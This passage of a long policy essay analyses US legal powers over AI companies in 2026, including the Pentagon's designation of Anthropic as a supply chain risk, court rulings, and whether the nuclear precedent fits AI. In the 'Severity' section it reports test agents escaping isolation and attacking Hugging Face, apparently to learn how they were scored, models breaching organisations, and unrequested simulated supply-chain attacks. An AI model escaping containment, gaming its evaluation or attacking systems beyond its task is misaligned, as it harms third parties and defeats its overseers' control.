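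The Pentagon could have demanded the existing Claude model without the contract clauses forbidding surveillance and autonomous weapons. Government lawyers would argue that this changed only the conditions of sale, not the model. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude. Under the regulations, a company may normally refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, and that the phrase about conditions arguably favours the government.

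The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, though the government could answer that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A court might hesitate to find such a large power in a definition. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what its model will say and do, but the Supreme Court has not settled that question.

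According to Rozenshtein, the closest earlier dispute is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have had a stronger case against Anthropic under the DPA, because Congress wrote that law to compel companies.

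Rozenshtein also expects the major questions doctrine to help Anthropic. Under that doctrine, judges doubt that Congress granted vast powers in vague language. He writes that the Supreme Court had just used it to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. But only three justices relied on that reasoning, so the doctrine is less certain to help than he suggests, particularly with a law whose purpose is to let presidents direct industry.

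If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest and, within days, asked a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win in court, because legal uncertainty could be enough to make the company give in. A similar threat had worked on aircraft makers in 1917, but Anthropic kept both restrictions.

### Exclusion in place of compulsion

The Pentagon never invoked the act against Anthropic, as Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth issued a supply chain risk designation, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. He found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that the danger was urgent and that no milder measure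 was reasonably available. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Rozenshtein had found it hard to reconcile the two threats. Hegseth was prepared to call Claude both essential to the government and too risky for it to use. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since an army may badly need a product and still distrust the company that controls it. But the department moved from one to the other so quickly that it suggests officials had decided to end the restrictions before they chose which danger to cite as legal grounds.

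A designation does not force a company to make or hand over anything, so it falls outside the scale of controls set out earlier. It could still hurt a firm more than a priority order would, because the firm loses other customers as well as a government contract. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it was harder to justify declaring that supplier a security risk and barring every contractor from using it in defence work.

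Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, tried to protect companies in this position by amending a bill to renew the DPA. His amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting a firm for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

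### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. One of the statutes, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that this definition did not describe an American company openly enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith, and she set aside the designation made under that section.

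Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. This finding does not depend on the definition of a supply chain risk, so a better-drafted statute would not have made the designation lawful. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that she issued a permanent injunction against the government.

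### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Hegseth had made it under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

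Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view, the company's motive did not matter. The judges accepted that Claude had refused some requests from government users, and noted a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

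The evidence for this fear was mixed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could offer updates. A commander has good reason to want to know in advance what a system will refuse to do, but Anthropic had openly told the department which uses it opposed, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

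The majority's reading of "manipulate" has some support in the text, because extracting data does not always require malice either. But every supplier decides how its own product works. If that counts as manipulation, the main limits on the power are the Secretary's own findings that the risk is significant and that milder measures would not suffice, and the majority accepted both.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the decision because it meant that "no private company will insert their opinions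 in the chain of command". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports both reactions. Michael's point is a strong reason for the military to choose another supplier, but it does not show that the original supplier endangers the country.

Anthropic also complained that it had no proper chance to respond before the designation. Katsas replied that the department had promptly told the company what it had done and why, and had let it contest the decision. According to the company's later petition, the majority treated any earlier shortcomings as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That is an odd reason to excuse the lack of a hearing, since fair procedure is most needed to restrain an official who has firmly made up his mind.

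The Belmarsh judges tested Britain's claims about terrorism against the exceptions in its own law. Hegseth's claim of urgency can be tested in a similar way against his department's deadline. He declared an urgent need for immediate action, but the department then allowed 180 days to remove the software. Removing software from military systems takes time, so the deadline does not prove that the danger was slight, but it makes it harder to see why there was no time to hear the company first.

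### Why the courts disagreed

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 | Procurement law of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of Anthropic's restrictions | Good-faith enforcement of a contract | Manipulation of the product, whatever the motive |
| Retaliation for speech | Found | Rejected |
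| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two courts disagree mostly because of the statutes. A company can be "any person" without being an adversary, so both courts could be reading Congress's language correctly.

Lin's and Katsas's findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential. Lin's case also covered wider restrictions on the company, which may explain part of the difference. When officials have both motives, a judge has to decide whether they would have acted the same way if the company had refused the term without making public statements.

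The government needed to win only one of the cases, because either designation is enough to keep Claude out of defence contracts. The D.C. Circuit's decision also carries more weight as precedent, because Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to that court and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. A week later, Catholic theologians and former officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Law360, 2026). The request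 was still pending then.

Neither court decided what the DPA allows, because Hegseth never issued an order under it. The D.C. Circuit's decision might even help Anthropic in a dispute over such an order. Katsas found that the company had trained its restrictions into the model, which suggests that the Pentagon would have needed some retraining, as well as the deletion of contract clauses, to get everything it wanted. Rozenshtein considers a demand for retraining harder to defend under Title I than a demand to delete the clauses.

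### A voluntary accord and a task force

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that the firms had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

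The newspaper editors who voluntarily kept quiet about uranium in 1943 were protecting a secret in a war they wanted to win, and they lost little by staying silent. AI companies have more to gain from abandoning voluntary restraint, since a firm that delays a product for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. An outside auditor could help if it published its findings.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The Force is due to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and to produce a report. The consultation imposes no obligations, but the report could recommend compulsory measures.

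The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI, deal with Clayton's group and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". The department is mainly concerned with misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors can pursue such misuse under ordinary law, so the task force needs no emergency power.

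### The prospect of nationalisation

Nationalisation, the lasting transfer of a firm or industry to state ownership, comes up often in this debate, but fewer people have proposed it in that strict sense than the word's frequent use suggests. Aschenbrenner thought it possible but expected something milder. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government would gradually gain control through contracts, regulation and security rules while private investors kept their shares. During the Anthropic dispute the analyst Ben Thompson argued, by analogy with nuclear weapons, that no state would leave so powerful a technology under a private company's control. His argument supports some form of state control, but not necessarily state ownership.

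Under the steel case ruling, a president would need authority from Congress to nationalise an AI company by order. The selective service law's clause on taking over plants comes closest to granting it, but Congress wrote that clause for factories, and taking over an office or data centre would be of little use if the engineers resigned.

Buying shares is legally much easier. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel by agreement. An owner who sells willingly has no injury to sue over, so courts would rarely review such purchases. The bill to renew the DPA would limit share purchases under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

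### The Defense Production Act after September 2026

On 2 September Trump signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), which the House had passed by 370 votes to 48. The law extended the act by ten weeks to 11 December, when the government's temporary funding also ends. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the extension among rules on hemp, highways and African trade, so a vote for the package was not a considered judgement about emergency powers over industry.

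Trump used the act the following month to support the oil industry, without ordering any company to do anything. On 22 October he determined under section 303 of Title III that producing, refining and moving petroleum was essential to national defence. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Trump waived some of the section's requirements so that the Defense Secretary could buy oil-related goods and finance projects more quickly.

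This decision responded to a real shortage. The war with Iran had limited energy shipments around the world since the end of February, and Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries had made the shortage worse. Armies also depend on diesel. But the United States was already the largest producer of crude oil, at about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, and Trump blamed the shortfall partly on slow financing and permits. New pipelines take years to build, so they would do little to help in a war already under way.

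The determination also came twelve days before the midterm elections, in which fuel prices were a problem for Trump's party, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* noted. A week earlier Vice President J.D. Vance had promised money under the act for a refinery in Texas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York as well. This fits Grabow's warning about Title III subsidies, though it doesn't prove that politics decided where the money went.

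Trump's use of the act in June, for voluntary planning among arms makers, had a clearer military purpose. CBS News cited an estimate that American forces might have fired more than half their stocks of four important weapons at Iran. Two days before the memorandum became public, Hegseth had dismissed talk of a munitions crisis as "a manufactured story", though the act does not require a crisis.

At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. Another short-term funding law looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House suggested one that would run to 31 March 2027. If the new law did not extend the DPA, most of the act would lapse on 11 December, as it had for several weeks in 2025.

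The longer-term House bill, *H.R. 7688* (2026), was introduced on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. It would require a declared emergency or disaster before the main compulsory powers could be used. But a president who wanted to compel an AI company could probably cite one of the dozens already in force, unless courts required the order to relate to that emergency.

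## 2026: whether the nuclear precedent fits AI

A president may have the legal power to compel an AI company but no good reason to use it. People most often justify using it by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which no government leaves in private hands. If the resemblance is close, the nuclear monopoly that Congress created in 1946 is a serious precedent for AI. Otherwise, the laws on aircraft, medicines or guns may be better models.

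### Thompson's prediction

Ben Thompson published the best-known version of the argument, *Anthropic and Alignment*, in Stratechery in early March 2026, days after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, he reasoned, a company that controls it and sets conditions for the armed forces is building a power base that could rival the state. He concluded that the government would then either make the company subordinate, or destroy it or remove its chief executive.

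Thompson admitted that current models do not rival the US military, so his argument depends on where the technology is heading. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had argued that elected leaders, rather than corporate executives, should regulate the military. Thompson agreed, but his own point, that the United States could not tolerate an independent centre of power, does not depend on democracy.

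Thompson meant this as a prediction, and later said he had not been judging whether the government's conduct was good or bad. The prediction is plausible, though its two options were too stark. By the autumn Anthropic had lost its place in defence contracts, but it had kept its restrictions and its chief executive and had signed an accord with the president. Thompson could answer that AI was not yet powerful enough to test his claim.

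Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for government oversight of AI, objects that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments do to telling people to accept it. The objection is partly fair. Thompson wrote that he did not want Anthropic destroyed, but he also advised it to align itself with reality and preferred that the government hold such power rather than Amodei. The difference matters because the argument from precedent depends on whether state control was justified, not on how often states have taken it.

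Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, also pointed out that Congress was absent from the dispute, even though Thompson's first option leaves decisions about AI to Congress and the president.

### Why AI might differ from steel

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, argues that the president has an inherent power to intervene in AI companies unless Congress overrides him. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, but the essay distinguishes that case on the grounds that steel companies were not developing "a potential threat to the existence of the state".

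The essay proposes a fairly mild power, mostly a demand for information. Private owners would keep their companies, but the government would pay non-voting directors to sit on the boards of leading AI companies. These directors could read every internal document about AI development and would have some say in deciding whether projects were safe. They would report regularly on the risks, and the president would pass their reports to Congress. The order would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

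AI does differ from steel, but the difference gives the essay's legal argument less support than it needs. Truman wanted the steel that the mills produced, whereas the government would fear AI itself, so its action would be more like a quarantine than a requisition. But Justice Black asked where the president's power came from, not how grave the danger was. Two of the justices who ruled against Truman left open what a president might do in a worse emergency, and the essay treats that question almost as settled. It also suggests that in a true emergency a president could ignore a ruling against him, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. That would let the president decide whether his own claim of an emergency was good enough.

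The essay also uses "survival" in two senses. Its main evidence is an estimate from *The Economist* of a 5 per cent chance that AI will exterminate humanity, although many of the experts the magazine consulted saw no such risk. The essay compares this with a road crossing where 5 per cent of pedestrians die, but people can count those deaths, whereas the extinction estimate is only an opinion, however well informed.

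Anyone who accepts the 5 per cent figure must also accept at least that much danger to the United States, though the remedies differ. Government directors might keep a company from challenging the American state, but they would do little about a dangerous system that someone else built abroad.

### AI as industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons. The first is that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed how the whole economy works. If Thompson's reasoning had applied to the industrial revolution, governments could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Industry also produced chemical weapons and bombers, and free societies restricted those weapons without taking over industry as a whole.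 Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

Patel's second reason is that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. A government that can sign a voluntary contract with one of them has a weak case for overriding another company's property rights. He concedes that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, leaving it in private hands would be unacceptable. Much of his disagreement with Thompson is therefore about how many companies will be able to build the most powerful systems.

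The comparison with industry has limits. A ban on a destructive use works best when the police can catch offenders before they do too much harm, but a single engineered virus could kill millions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that can produce anything. On this view, society has to decide which products belong on the open market, and developers have to work with governments or universities on valuable products that are too dangerous to sell to everyone. The nuclear analogy would then apply only to the weapon-like products. Separating these from the rest is difficult in practice, because one model may make both kinds and users sometimes get around its safeguards.

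### AI as a weapon

The economics writer Noah Smith sides with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force because it cannot make laws or protect the public if a private militia can defeat it. Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a company that fully controlled it would in effect rule the country.

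However, a state can keep its monopoly on force without owning every company that makes weapons. Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds the missiles that carry nuclear warheads on American submarines, and the government decides who may buy them. Smith's argument therefore supports strict control over what AI companies may sell, and to whom, more than it supports nationalisation.

Smith separately argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could soon act as weapons for any individual who uses them. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a deadly virus and have a laboratory make a sample. He acknowledges that a driver can use a car to kill a crowd, and that governments allow cars because the economy depends on them. But he suspects that the main reason nobody regulates agents as weapons is that nobody has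 yet used one in a major attack.

Smith's two arguments support different controls. Licensing users might stop the teenager, but it would leave the company as powerful as before. Military control of the company would protect the state from the company's executives, but the teenager could still use a model from another country.

### Oversight and coercion

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and then opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Wiblin, one of those people, answers that how the government uses that control matters. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when he closes them at random and demands bribes. Similarly, someone can want safety tests for every AI company and still oppose punishing one company for refusing a contract term.

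He also asks what a government would do if it really thought companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. It would probably regulate the whole industry, stop designs from leaking to China, ask Congress for new laws and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In March 2026 he saw the government doing none of this. The accord that six companies signed in September is closer to what he describes, but it is voluntary.

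Like the judges in the Belmarsh case, Wiblin compares a government's claim with its other actions. The comparison gives good evidence about why officials acted but weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because officials can act for poor reasons even when a danger is real.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, which few factories can make |
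| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file |
| Civilian use | Power stations use related technology but not bombs | The same model may write software and find security flaws |
| Private ownership | Almost none when the government took control | Private investors own the leading American developers |
| Number of rivals | One country in 1945 and nine today | Several American companies and a growing number of Chinese ones |

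Chips offer the closest parallel. Hatz describes proposals to track them much as inspectors track uranium, and cites a 2023 study by Baker, who thinks governments could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones if they focus on chips and prepare early. But Hatz also reviews work by Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a publicly released trained model. Mark and Scher add that more efficient methods may eventually let people develop capable AI on ordinary hardware. Controlling chips may therefore become less effective over time, whereas a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

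Copying makes the theft of an AI model much more serious, because the thief, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can make as many copies as he likes. This is a good reason to require strong security at AI companies. It also means control would be very hard to restore after a leak.

There are more rivals now than in 1946, when Congress could monopolise nuclear technology partly because no other country had a bomb. Patel expects many organisations to match today's best models within a year. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed about 46 for a model that anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Such an index is a crude guide to dangerous abilities, but the scores suggest that Patel is right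 to expect competition. The New Republic essay predicted that China's government would keep AI under some kind of control, but any such control has not stopped Chinese companies from giving powerful models away.

Governments also disagree about the danger itself. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did. Several of the writers Hatz reviews think there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI, which makes strict controls harder to negotiate and defend.

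The monopoly of 1946 is a poor precedent for AI as a whole on every row of the table except scarce materials. It fits a narrower target better, such as an AI model that could reliably help someone make a biological weapon.

### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher examine two ways American law could control AI before an emergency begins. One is a licensing system that would require developers to show that a model was safe before training it, releasing it or offering access to it online. Their examples are the approval of aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors. The other is to classify dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the model.

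They think licensing would be easier to defend in court. Judges might treat it as a prior restraint on speech, but they accept licensing rules that include:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence;
- prompt decisions;
- a right to go to court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Supreme Court has also let the government restrict some speech without proving that an attack is imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it allowed the government to stop an aid group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, reasoning that even harmless help could free resources for violence.

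Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects a model's weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them. They rely partly on a distinction that the Ninth Circuit drew in *Bernstein*, but the court later withdrew that opinion, which makes their argument less secure. The code used to train a model is more likely to count as speech, because people read, discuss and teach it.

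Classification would have to meet the much stricter test that Judge Warren applied in *Progressive*, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Nuclear officials could point to the destruction the bomb had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The incidents of 2026 have done little to change this because they came from models that companies were running, not from published papers, so they strengthen the case for licensing more than the case for secrecy.

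Secrecy might not work either. Hatz cites Toby Ord's judgement that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can damage deliberation inside the organisation that keeps it. Most AI research would not meet the Corson panel's condition about foreign sources, because Chinese laboratories do similar work. Classification would probably slow some rivals, but it would also keep outside researchers from checking whether the work was safe.

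Both systems would need a new statute. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act a risky basis for either, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of goods, not to make products safer.

### Severity

The evidence of severe danger is strongest for cyberattacks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

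On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version in a simulation with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

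The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Smith's example of the teenager depends on how much the 2026 models help beginners, which no published laboratory trial seems to have tested. Companies also have conflicting motives when they assess their own products, because they can use an alarming result to advertise a model's power and a reassuring one to justify selling it.

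These findings are enough to show a serious danger to the public. A large attack on hospitals and power grids could disrupt what the European court in *Lawless* called the organised life of the community. IEEPA might still not apply, because it requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and the July incidents began in American companies.

People disagree about whether AI could threaten the survival of the American state. It might if a hostile government gained a decisive military lead, or if a company became as powerful as Thompson fears, but neither has happened. This evidence is not yet enough to judge whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who fear this mostly worry about future systems far more capable than those tested in 2026.

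### Imminence

Cyber harm is already happening, but forecasts of more powerful AI differ by decades. In May 2026 Clark gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about artificial general intelligence that same spring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median date as 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047.

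The two forecasts are about different events. The institute's standard is demanding because AI must outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. Clark works for a company that benefits if investors expect rapid progress, though he is also close to the research.

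Neither date is an estimate of when a threat to survival would begin, because an AI system could become dangerous long before it could do every desk job, or remain safe even after it could. In 1941 the MAUD committee could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, how powerful the explosion would be and when the first bomb might be ready. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, because researchers do not know what abilities or how much computing power would put a state or humanity in danger.

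A government could not currently show that a threat to the state's survival is imminent in the sense that Walzer or the European Commission of Human Rights required, though some well-informed people believe such a threat is only a few years away. Opinions differ even more about the threat to humanity's survival, because forecasters also disagree about whether a very capable system would escape human control. This uncertainty favours early measures that the government can withdraw.

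### Whether ordinary law is enough

Emergency powers are harder to justify where ordinary law could deal with the danger. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal. In July 2026 the EU postponed another set of duties, on "high-risk" uses, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay is weak evidence of how the EU would handle a catastrophe.

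American states have moved ahead of Congress. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws give officials information, but they fall far short of a licensing system and can do little about models developed abroad.

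Amodei thinks legislation is painfully slow compared with AI, which could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress may need to act. Agencies are slow too. Mark and Scher describe White House reviews of up to 90 days both before and after a period for public comment. The steps they list for approving the forms companies would have to fill in add up to almost nine months, by which time a licensing rule could be out of date.

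Congress could remove most of these delays by writing exceptions into the statute. Agencies can also skip the comment period for good cause, and a 2012 government audit found that they had published about a third of federal rules without advance notice. Congress can act quickly, as it did when it passed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima. Some of the industry would now accept a federal law. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

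It is therefore too early to judge whether ordinary law is adequate. New York's law has not taken effect, and Congress has not tried a general law on AI safety. Amodei is right that waiting could be dangerous, but a president who claims that ordinary law has failed should be able to give a specific example.

### Whether state control would reduce the danger

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, unless governments change course. They nevertheless oppose a US national project that would race to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. The table gives their subjective ratings of the risk under three policies.

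| Risk | Light regulation, much as now | US national project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse it | High | Low | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High | Low |
| A lasting tyranny or other harmful order | Medium | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project would do well against misuse because the government could keep dangerous models from spreading. But it would make war more likely, since China or Russia might see an American monopoly as a threat and try to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under both light regulation and a national project, so they do not clearly show that a national project would worsen that risk. They expect trouble because engineers in a race would have little time for caution. They also acknowledge that a government might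 find it easier to stop one central project than several competing companies.

The government would have to want to stop AI development. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent got around its controls, whereas Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). One pause does not show that companies are reliable, and OpenAI acted only after several incidents. But it is hard to assume that officials who fear losing to China would be more cautious than the company's managers.

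Patel is more worried about what a government would do with AI at home. He estimates that an AI system could examine an image from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price continued to fall tenfold each year, as he expects, the cost would be about $300 million two years later. His figures leave out the cost of collecting the images, but he is probably right that expense will not protect people's privacy for long. If the state owned the best AI systems, fewer outsiders would be in a position to refuse such work.

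State ownership does not guarantee security. In 2017 criminals or foreign agents used a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

Some forms of state control would probably reduce some dangers. Security rules could make models harder to steal, and independent tests before release could catch some dangerous abilities. The case for a national project is disputed even if the only aim is to protect the American state, because a lead over China might deter an attack or provoke one. The case is weaker if the aim is humanity's survival, since a faster race could make it more likely that someone builds a system nobody can control.

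The international halt that Barnett and Scher prefer would require more government power in some respects, because states would have to monitor chips around the world and enforce limits on their use. They accept that central control over computing could lead to tyranny. Their plan also faces the problem that defeated Baruch's. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to attack. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.
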